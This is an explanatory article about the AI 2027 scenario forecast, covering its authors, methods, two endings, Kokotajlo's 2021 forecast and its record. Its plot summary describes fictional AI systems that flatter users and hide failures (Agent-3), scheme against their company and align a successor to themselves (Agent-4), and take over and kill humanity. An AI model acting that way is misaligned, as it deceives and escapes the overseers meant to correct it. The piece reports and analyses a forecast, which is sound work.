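# AI 2027: why its authors published a dated scenario, and how they answered the charge that it feeds the AI race

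## What AI 2027 is and what is disputed about it

AI 2027 is a dated story that forecasts how artificial intelligence might overtake human abilities. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published it on 3 April 2025. The story starts in mid-2025 and follows one American company, month by month, as it hands AI research over to its own AI systems. Progress accelerates, the systems turn out to have goals that nobody meant to give them, and in October 2027 a committee has to decide whether to keep using them. The story has two endings. In one, the committee presses on and AI wipes out humanity in 2030. In the other, it slows down, humanity survives, and a group of ten to twenty executives and officials controls a machine far cleverer than any person.

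Four people wrote the content. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, worked on governance at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He quit in 2024 because he thought it was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times column from launch week. He was already known as a forecaster for a 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like". Eli Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the forecasting initiative at RAND, an American think tank. Thomas Larsen had founded an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, specialised in forecasting the production and use of AI chips. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, volunteered to rewrite their draft. On the project's *About Us* page, the four credit him with "the fun parts" and themselves with the boring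 ones.

*AI 2027* is an interactive website with a dashboard that updates its figures as the reader scrolls. The person who copied the first half onto the Effective Altruism Forum told readers to go to the original for this dashboard. For 2026, it shows OpenBrain, the company in the story, with revenue of $35 billion and a need for 6 gigawatts of power. Pop-out boxes explain the technical steps, footnotes give the arithmetic, and separate research papers cover the forecasts behind the plot.

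The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a scenario forecast, a dated story that sets down its authors' best guess about the future. In the introduction, they give predictive accuracy as their goal and call the scenario "not a recommendation or exhortation". They did not claim to know the date. When they published, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for human-level AI, but the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving were somewhat later. Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, has the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

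### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as people can, but there is no agreed exact definition. The Times column calls it "a fuzzy term for human-level machine intelligence". Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that an American defence bill set up a committee to plan for AGI without defining it. An earlier version referred to systems able to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. A predicted date for AGI therefore means little unless one knows which definition it uses.

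Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task, which goes further than AGI. AI 2027 places intermediate milestones between today's systems and superintelligence, and defines them more precisely than AGI.

| Milestone | What the system can do | Date in the race ending | Speed of algorithmic progress, against humans alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the best human in AI research, faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | 4 times |
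| Superhuman AI researcher | The same, for all the cognitive work of AI research | August 2027 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 | 2,000 times |

The last column gives what AI 2027 calls the AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company using AI makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without it. AI 2027 attributes about half of all AI progress to better algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into ability. The other half comes from adding computing power, which continues at its ordinary pace. A multiplier of 10 therefore speeds up overall AI progress only about five times.

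Even so, the effect compounds, because better AI does better research, which produces better AI. The resulting burst of progress is usually called an intelligence explosion. AI 2027 includes two limits on its speed. Experiments need chips, so in March 2027 a workforce of 200,000 AI copies, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed, only quadruples the pace of algorithmic progress. Research also runs into diminishing returns. If human scientists would have reached the limits of a line of work after five to ten years, AI systems that make research 100 times faster reach the same limits after roughly 18 to 37 days.

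An AI system is misaligned when its goals differ from those its makers intended. This can happen because nobody writes a model's goals into it line by line. In AI 2027, the company sets out what it wants in a document called the Spec, then trains the model until its behaviour looks right. But trainers can check honesty only where they can check the answer. Elsewhere, claims that merely look true earn the same reward as true ones, and the model ends up with whatever habits score best. AI 2027 distinguishes two degrees of misalignment. Agent-3 flatters its users and covers up its failures but doesn't plot against anyone. Its successor, Agent-4, has its own aims and schemes against the company to achieve them.

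The last idea is the race, in which each side hurries for fear of the other. Two countries might both prefer to test every new system for a year, but neither dares to do so alone, because the rival could use that year to build an irreversible lead. Neither can easily see inside the other's data centres, either. Rival companies within a country face the same problem. In their summary of the scenario's lessons, the AI Futures Project team predict that an international race toward superintelligence will lead to cut corners on safety. The Center for AI Safety drew a similar lesson from the plot in *AI Safety Newsletter 51*, that technical and political factors both drive the risk.

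### The plot and its two endings

AI 2027 uses a composite company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one. OpenBrain's Chinese counterpart is DeepCent. In late 2025, OpenBrain is building the world's largest data centres and focusing on AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster. China is short of advanced chips, and that year its leadership begins to pool the country's researchers and computing power around DeepCent.

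In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress. In February Chinese intelligence steals its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever has them run a copy. The US government responds with cyberattacks, and both sides reposition forces around Taiwan. Agent-3, the superhuman coder, follows in March. In July OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and sells a cheaper version to the public. Agent-4 arrives in September and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Its work includes designing its successor, which it plans to align to itself instead of to the Spec. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs of this but no proof. In October, with DeepCent two months behind, a whistleblower leaks their memo to the New York Times, and the government puts its own people on an Oversight Committee alongside the company's leaders.

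In the race ending of AI 2027, the committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then builds Agent-5, which makes itself indispensable to the company, the government and the armed forces. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace treaty that in fact serves the AIs, and both countries replace their systems with a jointly designed one that inherits the goals of both. In mid-2030 this system finds people in the way of its factories and kills them with biological weapons.

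In the slowdown ending, the vote is six to four for slowing down. Outside researchers join OpenBrain, catch Agent-4 in contradictory lies, and gather enough evidence to shut it down. The company returns to models that reason in readable English, so humans can follow their plans. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives him powers over private industry, to move most of the computing power of rival American firms to OpenBrain. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, about four months later than in the race ending, but this time it obeys the Oversight Committee. A treaty with China follows, then great prosperity. AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee ever gives up its power.

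The race with China continues in this version too. After the slowdown, the President chooses to pursue outright victory rather than compromise, and the treaty comes only after a military build-up on both sides. The authors think the committee was right to slow down, but they reject many of the later decisions in both branches and call the slowdown ending's technical assumptions optimistic. They also trust the early chapters more than the late ones. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power and test scores. For 2027, when AI begins to speed up its own development, they thought events could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster than in the story.

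### The two disputes

The first dispute is about whether a specific, dated story helps people think. The authors hold that working through the whole picture exposes questions that a general warning hides, and that concrete predictions let people check years later who was right. Alexander also wanted the story to be detailed enough to provoke people who disagreed into writing their own. Lunt quotes him on this in *My AI Predictions for 2027* before writing one.

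Ali Farhadi, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, told the Times that the forecast did not seem to be based on scientific evidence or on how AI was actually developing. The Times columnist thought the exercise was worth doing but worried that its drama could distract from duller possibilities, such as AI that mostly behaves well.

A separate argument is about whether the scenario speeds up the race it describes. Saffron Huang, in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, called the attempt at accurate prediction "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". She argued that the authors' forecasting credentials and very specific narrative give readers, especially those new to AI, the illusion that the near-term scenarios are all but inevitable. Applied to the race, the charge is that executives and officials who believe AGI is close,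 and that a rival is even closer to it, will hurry and take fewer precautions. The forecast would then help bring about what it predicts.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors anticipated the objection, saying in footnotes that they are not mixing prediction with recommendation, hope the events they depict never happen, and do not want to hype AI. They published anyway, arguing that superintelligence could plausibly arrive by the end of the decade and that society is "nowhere near prepared", as Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) put it in the printed edition of *AI 2027*. In July 2026 the group also published a recommendation, "AI 2040: Plan A", which urges the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

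## The 2021 forecast that stopped at 2026

AI 2027 was the second dated history of the future that Kokotajlo published. The first grew out of an online "vignettes workshop" at AI Impacts, a small think tank that forecasts the course of AI, which he had joined in 2019. In a 2025 interview, jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, he warned that his memory was rusty but recalled that the organisers started a timer and everyone wrote a short story about how they thought things would go. Many participants treated it as a fiction contest and wrote about a character, such as a woman in 2035 talking to her AI husband. Kokotajlo wrote a dated timeline that began in the present.

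Kokotajlo wrote the draft in a couple of hours, but turning it into a blog post took him, at a rough guess, two months of half-time work. By then he was at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies the worst ways advanced AI could turn out. The group wanted a collection of such stories for its strategy discussions. *What 2026 looks like* appeared on 6 August 2021 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. OpenAI's best-known language model was then GPT-3, which continued whatever text a user typed, and ChatGPT would not be released for almost sixteen months.

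### Writing one year at a time

The method was to write a history of 2022, then write a history of 2023 as though the imagined events of 2022 had really happened, and so on for each later year.

The forecast differs from a list of predictions because each year has to follow from the ones before it. In the story, excitement about AI is "insane" in 2023, so Kokotajlo had to decide what happened to it in 2024. He had it fade because the unrealistic expectations of 2022 and 2023 hadn't come true. Someone answering separate questions about 2024 would not have had to account for the earlier excitement. The plot rested partly on ordinary extrapolation. For the falling cost of training, Kokotajlo mostly borrowed the work of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had forecast how much computing power advanced AI would need and when it would become affordable. He assumed somewhat faster technical progress than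 she did, and somewhat less willingness to spend. He later called these trends the skeleton of the story and the plot its flesh.

The author of a year-by-year scenario has to make a lot up. Kokotajlo wrote that he kept asking himself what would really happen, which made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future". At several points he left in an event that seemed implausible to him because he couldn't think of anything better. If each year's account has an even chance of being broadly right, provided the years before it were right, all five years will be right only about 3 per cent of the time. He expected the real world to diverge from his scenario quickly.

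A reader of the post suggested that the length of a scenario's time steps could affect its dates. Someone writing in one-year steps might feel obliged to make something happen every year, and might spread much the same story over twice the time if the steps were two years long. Judging by the debate around the post, nobody has tested this.

### The reasons he gave in 2021

Kokotajlo's first reason was that trying to write down a concrete example teaches the writer something. It can show that a possibility is more or less plausible than it looked. One example he gives is the passage on what he called "chatbot class consciousness", in the story's final year. Once hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, some will ask the chatbots about their feelings. The companies will then have to decide which answers to train in, and users may find the safe answers dull. He told jasmi.news that he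 thought of this only because he was going year by year and asking what each change would affect.

He also thought that serious conversation about the future was too abstract. People argued about when economic growth would accelerate, or whether one actor or several would lead when AI took off, and a detailed story could complement those arguments. But he distrusted ordinary stories because most authors pick an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events follow from earlier ones, whether or not the result is entertaining or persuasive.

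Only the writer can check whether a scenario was really written forwards. Kokotajlo's median date for advanced AI was already around 2029, and his trends pointed the same way. He may well have let the plot follow the trends, but the finished text would look much the same to a reader if he had steered it towards his existing view.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Buck Shlegeris, who also works on AI safety, had shaped the project too. Christiano had written "tales of doom" that many people found helpful, but Kokotajlo noted that they contained hardly any dates, durations or numbers. Shlegeris had asked for someone to write out how AI goes wrong with that kind of detail, including the size of the world economy in every year up to an "insane intelligence explosion". He said he couldn't write even one such path that was consistent and plausible, except for a "ridiculously fast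 takeoff". Kokotajlo quoted the request in full, and *What 2026 looks like* meets about half of it. It gives a year-by-year path, but it ends before the explosion and contains almost nothing on the world economy, except that AI's effect on growth is too small to detect in 2024 and that growth still hasn't sped up in 2026.

Before the story starts, Kokotajlo also challenges anyone who later holds its errors against his judgment to produce their own vignette from 2021 that is about as detailed and more accurate. If they do, he would "bow deeply in respect". The challenge is partly fair, because critics who made no forecast in 2021 took no risk of being wrong, and a story with a hundred details will always contain mistakes. But hardly anyone writes such stories, so few critics could meet it, and a forecast can mislead people whether or not somebody else wrote a better one.

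One reader replied with his own predictions after half an hour's thought. His list for 2023 included a model accurate enough to pass the multistate bar exam, the multiple-choice part of the test for American lawyers. In March 2023, researchers reported that GPT-4 had passed it. The list was far too short to meet Kokotajlo's terms, but it shows that other people following the field closely could see a good part of what was coming.

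### Why it ended there

In 2021 Kokotajlo described the stop as temporary. He was posting the years 2022 to 2026 to get feedback that would help him write 2027 and later, and he planned to continue until the story reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc."

He explained why the forecast stopped at 2026 in a review that he added below the post shortly after ChatGPT came out. He had begun a chapter on 2027. By that point in the story an AI takeover was about to happen, so the unfinished draft includes one, followed by a singularity sometime between 2027 and 2029. He found takeover "difficult and confusing" to write about, wanted to post the rest first, and never finished the chapter.

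He thought, with regret, that readers who expected advanced AI to take another twenty years or more had accepted the published chapters without noticing that the events in them, if they happened, would be strong evidence that something drastic was about to follow. So he put the missing ending on the record. Outsiders can't check his account, because he never published the draft, but he gave it more than two years before AI 2027 appeared, when he had no scenario to promote. If it is accurate, his draft included the central event of AI 2027 well before that project began.

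When he introduced AI 2027 in April 2025, he wrote more bluntly that he had intended to keep predicting all the way to AGI and beyond but had "chickened out". This fits his earlier explanation that the writing was difficult, and adds that he lost his nerve, though he didn't say what had frightened him.

The evidence doesn't support the idea that Kokotajlo held the chapter back for fear of speeding up AI, which critics later accused AI 2027 of doing. He mentions no such worry in the 2021 post, the later review or his remark about chickening out. He told jasmi.news that he takes the worry seriously in connection with AI 2027, but he doesn't connect it with his 2021 decision.

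Kokotajlo's next job helps to explain why no sequel appeared until he had left it, though it can't explain why the story stopped in August 2021. OpenAI hired him about a year after the post, and while he worked there he was limited in what he could speculate about in public, according to Scott Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten. He wrote at least one more scenario during that time, which stayed private.

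### The record

Three people have publicly compared the post with events. Jonny Spicer (2025) scored the chapters on 2022, 2023 and 2024 in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, a LessWrong post from February 2025. Alexander listed a few hits and misses when he announced AI 2027 two months later. Collier (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo about his forecast, year by year, for the magazine Asterisk in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The main dated predictions turned out as follows.

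| What happens in the 2021 story | Year in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Companies tune language models into chatbots that people pay for | 2022 | ChatGPT launched in November 2022, somewhat weaker than Kokotajlo had expected models to be by then |
| Revenue covers the cost of training within about a year | 2023 | OpenAI's yearly revenue rate passed $2 billion by the end of 2023; training a top model cost upwards of $100 million |
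| The largest training run uses about 5×10²⁵ arithmetic operations | 2024 | Grok-2, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 3×10²⁵ |
| The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | 2024 | The US imposed controls in late 2022 |
| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | The shortage got worse |
| AI propaganda spreads widely | 2024 | No rise on that scale became visible |
| AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts | 2025 | Meta's Cicero did so in late 2022, with a catch |
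| Developers make models run longer instead of making them bigger | 2025 | Models of this kind were on sale by January 2025 |
| AI assistants do serious paid work | 2026 | Collier and Kokotajlo both count this as correct |

Kokotajlo's most impressive prediction was a shift towards running models for longer, made in 2021, when the obvious trend was towards bigger models. He imagined models writing notes to themselves before answering, then groups of models checking one another's work, which he called "bureaucracies". Developers now call the notes "chain of thought" and the groups "agent frameworks". In his story, the notes work poorly in 2024 and start to work well in 2025. Spicer's evaluation happens to confirm the shift. To test whether a machine could do the scoring, he used OpenAI's o3-mini, which has a setting for how long it reasons, and turned that setting to high.

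When Collier asked Kokotajlo how he had done it, he said he had reasoned about the obvious next step for each technology: a model that predicts text well can be trained to generate it, then to work through a problem in text, then to act. He thought he had "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

The Diplomacy prediction is harder to score. In this game seven players negotiate and make and break alliances, so an AI has to talk as well as plan. Alexander counts the prediction as right about the event but wrong about the date, because Meta's Cicero was playing well in 2022. Meta reported that Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game in an online league. But Cicero played anonymously, and Kokotajlo recalls that its makers kept it anonymous because humans who knew they faced an AI could have manipulated it into giving up its position.

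In the 2021 forecast, companies train language models on games such as Diplomacy, which turns chatbots into assistants that can act and, by 2026, do paid work. Kokotajlo told Collier that this was "totally wrong", because companies instead trained their agents on purpose-built exercises in mathematics, coding and web research. He was right about the outcome and its rough date but wrong about the method. He also expected assistants to play video games with their users, and later realised that processing the images would cost too much for the little revenue it would bring.

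The forecast's largest failure is propaganda, which takes up a good share of the text. In the story, campaigns and governments train models on what shifts opinion. By 2026 the internet has split into territories run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin, and American Mormons have built a "Christian Coalition" with its own email and social network. Kokotajlo told Collier that he "basically missed this", then added that the effect might be as big as he had said without anyone noticing, or close to nothing. The people who run bot farms have the evidence he had in mind, but they don't publish it. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, he pointed out that his admission concerned the 2021 story and not AI 2027, which barely mentions AI propaganda before mid-2026.

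The forecast was more clearly wrong about chip factories. Spicer counted seven new ones between 2022 and 2024. Three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced chips. Collier suggested to Kokotajlo that people who expect fast progress in AI underestimate how long physical things take. Kokotajlo rejected this as a general rule, saying he had been too cautious elsewhere. He had predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users for 2026, but he said the real number was in the billions.

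None of the three mentions a small, easily checked detail. In the 2024 chapter, political campaigns use AI heavily "in the lead-up to Harris' election", which seems to mean that Kamala Harris wins the presidency. Kokotajlo correctly guessed the Democratic candidate three years ahead, but Donald Trump won.

### How much one good forecast proves

People often cite Spicer's totals in support of Kokotajlo. To reach them, Spicer turned anything in the text that could pass for a prediction into a statement with a year. He marked each statement 0 for wrong, 1 for ambiguous or nearly right, and 2 for right. He also rated its difficulty from 1, for things already widely known, to 5, for things that no trend pointed to. Of 35 statements, he marked 19 entirely right.

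| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The share of statements that were entirely right fell from 78 per cent to 50 and then to 44. Spicer expected a decline, and any forecaster would show one. He found no errors on easy questions, since every statement he marked wrong had a difficulty of at least 3.

He said the marking was quick. He spent about an hour on it, relied mostly on intuition and did a shallow web search when he felt particularly unsure. His printed totals for the last two columns are each one too low, and his average mark of 1.43 out of 2 doesn't match the table, which gives about 1.34. Neither error changes the overall result much. The scoring by o3-mini was not a useful check, since it differed from his by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2.

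The marking wasn't independent either. Spicer changed several marks after showing a draft to Eli Lifland, who was then writing AI 2027 with Kokotajlo. Lifland hadn't reviewed every item carefully and didn't endorse every score. Alexander, another member of the team, was introducing its new forecast when he wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", a claim he qualified in the next paragraph. He also wrote that the post came two years before ChatGPT, though the gap was sixteen months. Collier had no part in AI 2027 and describes herself as a sensible moderate by temperament, but she did her marking in conversation with Kokotajlo. A blind assessment by people who had never heard of him would be better evidence than all three.

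Vague wording makes the grading even looser. "The hype is building" was treated as a prediction about 2022, though it's hard to see how any year could have refuted it. In the 2024 chapter, nobody trains anything substantially bigger than the year before. Spicer lists this among the most impressive predictions in the text, while Collier lists it among the things that didn't happen, because some companies did train bigger models. Kokotajlo has also changed his verdict on the chatbots with feelings. In October 2023 he reversed the prediction, reasoning that a handful of big companies would keep their chatbots bland whatever users wanted. In 2026 he judged it partly right and partly wrong. He conceded to Collier that his claims about chip factories weren't quantitative enough to judge properly.

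The items are also correlated as a side effect of conditioning. If chatbots catch on, excitement, startups, venture capital and revenue all tend to follow, so a scorer who counts each one separately is partly counting one good guess several times. Nineteen correct statements are therefore much weaker evidence than nineteen independent successes would be.

Luck in a large field doesn't explain the post's success well. When thousands of people publish forecasts, some do well by luck, and those are the ones everyone remembers. But very few people wrote dated, detailed scenarios in 2021, and LessWrong's moderators singled this one out before anyone could check it, because it was concrete enough to argue with.

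Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that probably dozens of people could have written the 2021 post as accurately, and that the others were busy building AI or trying to make it safe. Acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic had told him at the time that it seemed about right. By this account, the post's accuracy owes less to his own foresight than to expectations shared by a small group of insiders, which were much better than the public's in 2021.

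The question for AI 2027 is whether that group is still ahead of everyone else. Kokotajlo said in 2025 that many people at the AI companies expected something like AI 2027. He also acknowledged to Collier that some insiders, including Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, had been too optimistic about how soon AGI would come. He thinks people make far too much of those errors, given how many others dismissed AGI as science fiction for years.

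When asked how much his record should sway a doubter, Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." The 2021 story covered five years in which models went from predicting text to holding conversations, reasoning and acting. AI 2027 looks less far ahead but has to predict more changes, including AI systems that learn as they work, new designs and the intelligence explosion. Spicer's impression was that the specific technical claims in the 2021 post had held up better than the ones about society. Kokotajlo could get society badly wrong in 2021 and still write a good account of AI. AI 2027 leaves much less room for such errors because its two endings depend on a committee's vote and on what Washington and Beijing do next.

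## How AI 2027 was written and why it carries a date

Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that writing his private scenario at OpenAI changed his view of how companies behave in a race. He came to think that if one company pulls ahead and starts using its own AI to speed up its research, rivals a couple of months behind have an interest in raising a fuss about safety and calling for regulation, since they no longer have a lead to lose. He said this hadn't occurred to him until he worked through the sequence of events.

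Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo broke with OpenAI in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to produce the sequel he had promised in 2021. The writing seems to have begun before the organisation existed. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast in August (Filan, *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that he had written a first version in early 2024, with a little help from Kokotajlo.

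The team grew slowly. Larsen joined around the middle of 2024, followed by Jonas Vollmer, who handles operations, and Dean, who worked part-time on chips and security. Alexander began volunteering in October. Vollmer also helps manage Macroscopic Ventures, a fund that invested early in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. At launch, Alexander cited the investment as evidence of Vollmer's forecasting skill. The investment also linked Vollmer to a company in the kind of race that AI 2027 describes.

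Kokotajlo said the project took five people more than half a year of full-time work, and later in the same interview said it took a whole year. Lifland said three people worked full-time and Dean worked part-time for most of the project.

### Two passes through the same years

The team wrote the scenario in chronological order, one period at a time, as Kokotajlo had in 2021, starting with the months up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and did it again.

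Kokotajlo later called the discarded version a practice scenario. Its intelligence explosion was based on a simplified version of a published model by Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might improve once it automates its own development. The draft that became AI 2027 dates from December 2024, though Lifland says many features of his early version remained.

A second draft helps because writers who have already worked through 2027 know which facts about 2025 will matter later, such as how well the leading company guards its models. The team wrote that they weren't trying to reach any particular ending. I see no reason to doubt them, but they already knew how the first draft ended, so they couldn't start the second with as few expectations about its ending.

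Politics was the least systematic part of the scenario. The team had detailed forecasts of computing power but no model of elections or laws, so they asked people in Washington think tanks and congressional offices what they expected. In their first draft, they had to choose a winner of the 2024 presidential election, until they realized the vote would be over before they published. An early draft had California passing SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models. The bill failed, and the published story contains almost no meaningful regulation. It has Vice President Vance winning the 2028 election, but Kokotajlo told jasmi.news he wasn't confident Vance would even run.

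### The war games

When the draft reached 2027, the team stopped writing and played through the next events as a war game, or tabletop exercise. About 25 of these games informed the scenario, and the AI Futures Project later put the total at more than 30. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers, and journalists.

A game takes four hours and needs 8 to 14 people. It starts in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen model weights. The team chose that month because it was the last point in the scenario that felt anywhere close to a robust prediction. They thought that before then, governments were unlikely to intervene significantly and no company was likely to become secure enough to keep China out. After that, they expected major governments to consider extreme moves.

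Most games end with superintelligence. In some, the governments barely react and the leading company ends up with the power. The AI follows human intentions in some games but not in others. Cyberattacks have occurred in every game, an invasion of Taiwan in some, and a third world war in a few.

Kokotajlo's favourite example of what the games contributed is the lie detector. In one game, a player suggested asking the highly capable AIs to build a reliable polygraph, which the team thought was probably possible. The American and Chinese leaders could then test each other's officials every day for treaty violations, which made possible a treaty that neither side would otherwise have trusted. The American president also tested the loyalty of his own people and found that some of them had been pretending, which set off a coup and a countercoup.

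The team considered turning one of the games directly into the scenario, but instead wrote the story from scratch, borrowing ideas from several games.

That was a sensible use of the games, because they can turn up considerations that nobody at a desk had thought of, such as the lie detector. They are much weaker evidence of how likely anything is. Twenty-five games are a small sample, the players know they are in an exercise about AI getting out of hand, and a journalist playing the president for an afternoon has none of the president's constraints. The standard opening also assumes the superhuman coder and the theft, so the team had to rely on other evidence to judge whether either would happen by spring 2027.

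### Comments, then a new voice

At the end of December 2024 the team sent the draft out for its largest round of comments. More than 100 people replied, including dozens of experts on AI governance and dozens of technical experts. Those who agreed to be named on the website include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in the field, and Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about language models. Bengio also recommended the scenario publicly, though he added that nobody has a crystal ball. The people listed read the draft but could well have disagreed with most of it.

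The team spent the next few months answering the comments and building the website, which Lightcone Infrastructure, the company behind LessWrong, designed. Alexander rewrote several drafts during this period, including the last one, and his writing kept many readers going through a long technical document. He hadn't worked out the events of the scenario and took no credit for the forecast. Lifland said that Alexander spent far less time on the project than the others but was probably a very large contributor to its success.

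### Where the trend lines stop

For 2025 and 2026 the team mostly extrapolated existing trends. GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, roughly 70 times as many as GPT-3. In the story, OpenBrain trains Agent-1 with 4×10²⁷, 200 times as many as GPT-4. The team extrapolated algorithmic efficiency and benchmark scores in the same way. If one of these trends slows a little, Agent-1 arrives some months later and the rest of the period looks much the same.

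In the scenario, AI begins to speed up its own development in 2027, and progress no longer follows straight trend lines. A forecaster who slightly overrates Agent-2 will date Agent-3 too early, and will then overrate how much Agent-3 helps with Agent-4. The authors trusted their forecast much less after 2026, both because of this feedback and because 2027 was further away. They compared their task to predicting how a third world war would go in 2027, and thought theirs was harder because superhuman AI has less precedent.

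The AI Futures Project's uncertainty rises again around October 2027, when its writers have to guess the strategy of systems that outthink the best humans in most fields. They likened this to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. They could have said only that the AI would somehow find a way to win, but they thought the project would then lose much of its value.

The team picked specific answers that they knew were unlikely to be right. For Agent-4's goals, for example, they listed several hypotheses about what a misaligned AI might want and chose the one they found most plausible, which was that it would come to value things like knowledge and influence for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving this answer a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

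They also had to decide how many surprises to include. Lifland gave the example of a drastic event with a 3 per cent chance of happening in any given month. An author who writes down the most likely outcome for each month will always leave it out, even though the chance that it happens at least once in three years is about two in three, if the months are independent. A story written this way therefore has too few drastic events. Lifland thought the team probably should have included more wild events, although each one would have been easy for critics to attack.

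### Five supplements and the origin of 2027

The team published five research papers with the scenario, on computing power, timelines, the speed of takeoff, AI goals and security. They worked on the story and the papers in parallel for months, and some papers influenced the plot much more than others. Many readers mistakenly thought the story illustrated the output of the papers' models.

The scenario directly used the forecast of computing power, first drafted in early 2024, and the most likely answer from the paper on goals. The security paper mostly confirmed that China could steal the weights. The work on takeoff helped set the order and spacing of the milestones, but Lifland said the timelines and takeoff papers mainly explained the team's reasoning after the fact. Kokotajlo described the timelines model as mostly a sanity check.

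The year 2027 came from Kokotajlo's median estimate for AGI when the project began. According to Lifland's 2024 summary of his reasoning, AI systems were already very good at tasks that didn't require long chains of action, and companies had barely begun to train them on tasks that did. Kokotajlo thought a few more tenfold increases in that training might be enough for AGI. He also expected that by 2027, or even 2026, AI would have maxed out every test whose trend he could extend. This second point is weak evidence for AGI in 2027, since the tests could equally have been too easy.

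Better evidence arrived shortly before publication. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that the length of coding task they could complete, measured by the time it takes a skilled person, had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and faster since 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, extended this trend to the point where an AI would count as a superhuman coder. Their second model started from a test of AI research skills and added the time needed to close each remaining gap between the test and the real job. Nikola Jurkovic, who co-wrote only this supplement, got a median of 2027 from both models. Lifland got 2027 from the first and 2028 from the second.

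The modelling moved the two main authors' forecasts in opposite directions. A year before publication, Lifland expected AGI in the mid-2030s, but he moved his estimate to about 2031. Kokotajlo moved his from 2027 to 2028.

### How the hopeful ending came to be added

The team finished the race ending first, choosing at each step what seemed most plausible to them. They then went back to the committee's decision in October 2027 and asked what would most likely have to happen from there for humans to stay in control. The result was the slowdown ending, which went through several versions.

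Lifland told Filan that the team added a second ending to find out which decisions separated success from failure. He said they also worried that a single ending would make them look more certain of disaster than they were, and hoped that showing both outcomes would appeal to a wider range of readers.

In the published slowdown ending, two or three extra months are enough to solve the alignment problem. For a while, the team tried to write an ending in which humanity survives even if the problem takes much longer, but they couldn't write one that seemed realistic, because a long pause required too much of the US and Chinese governments. Lifland counted this failure as one of the useful results of the exercise, and said all the authors would agree that the people in the slowdown ending couldn't be very confident that things would go well.

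A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, wrote more bluntly in *Thoughts on AI 2027* that the slowdown contained "wildly optimistic miracles" and that people should read it as an exercise in hope. He guessed that he found it even less realistic than its authors did.

The failure to write a sturdier ending reflects where the story branches as well as the state of the world. Any ending that branches off in October 2027 starts with a rival two months behind and Agent-4 already running much of OpenBrain's daily work. A branch in 2025 or 2026 would have had more time to work with, and Kokotajlo said in mid-2025 that the team was working on two more endings that would branch off earlier.

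### Choosing the title

For most of the project the team called AI 2027 "our scenario". Kokotajlo first wanted to call it "What 2027 Looks Like", because the success of "What 2026 Looks Like" had inspired the project and he saw the new scenario as finishing the old story. For a while he also argued for "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Discussions with the others then convinced him that the title should be short and include "27". He hasn't said which arguments persuaded him.

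The team also surveyed people about the title. One participant later checked their answers and found they had ranked "What 2027 Looks Like" first, "Crunchtime 2027" second and "What Superintelligence Looks Like" third. In hindsight, they thought only the third would have been better than "AI 2027". Kokotajlo used "What Superintelligence Looks Like" as an unofficial subtitle when he announced the scenario on LessWrong.

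The survey's proposed web address for the alternative title also contained 2027, so readers would have seen the year anyway. Another participant in the discussion objected that only about seven paragraphs of the story describe what superintelligence looks like, and that almost all of it concerns the trends leading there and when powerful AI will arrive. On that view, "AI 2027" was the more accurate title.

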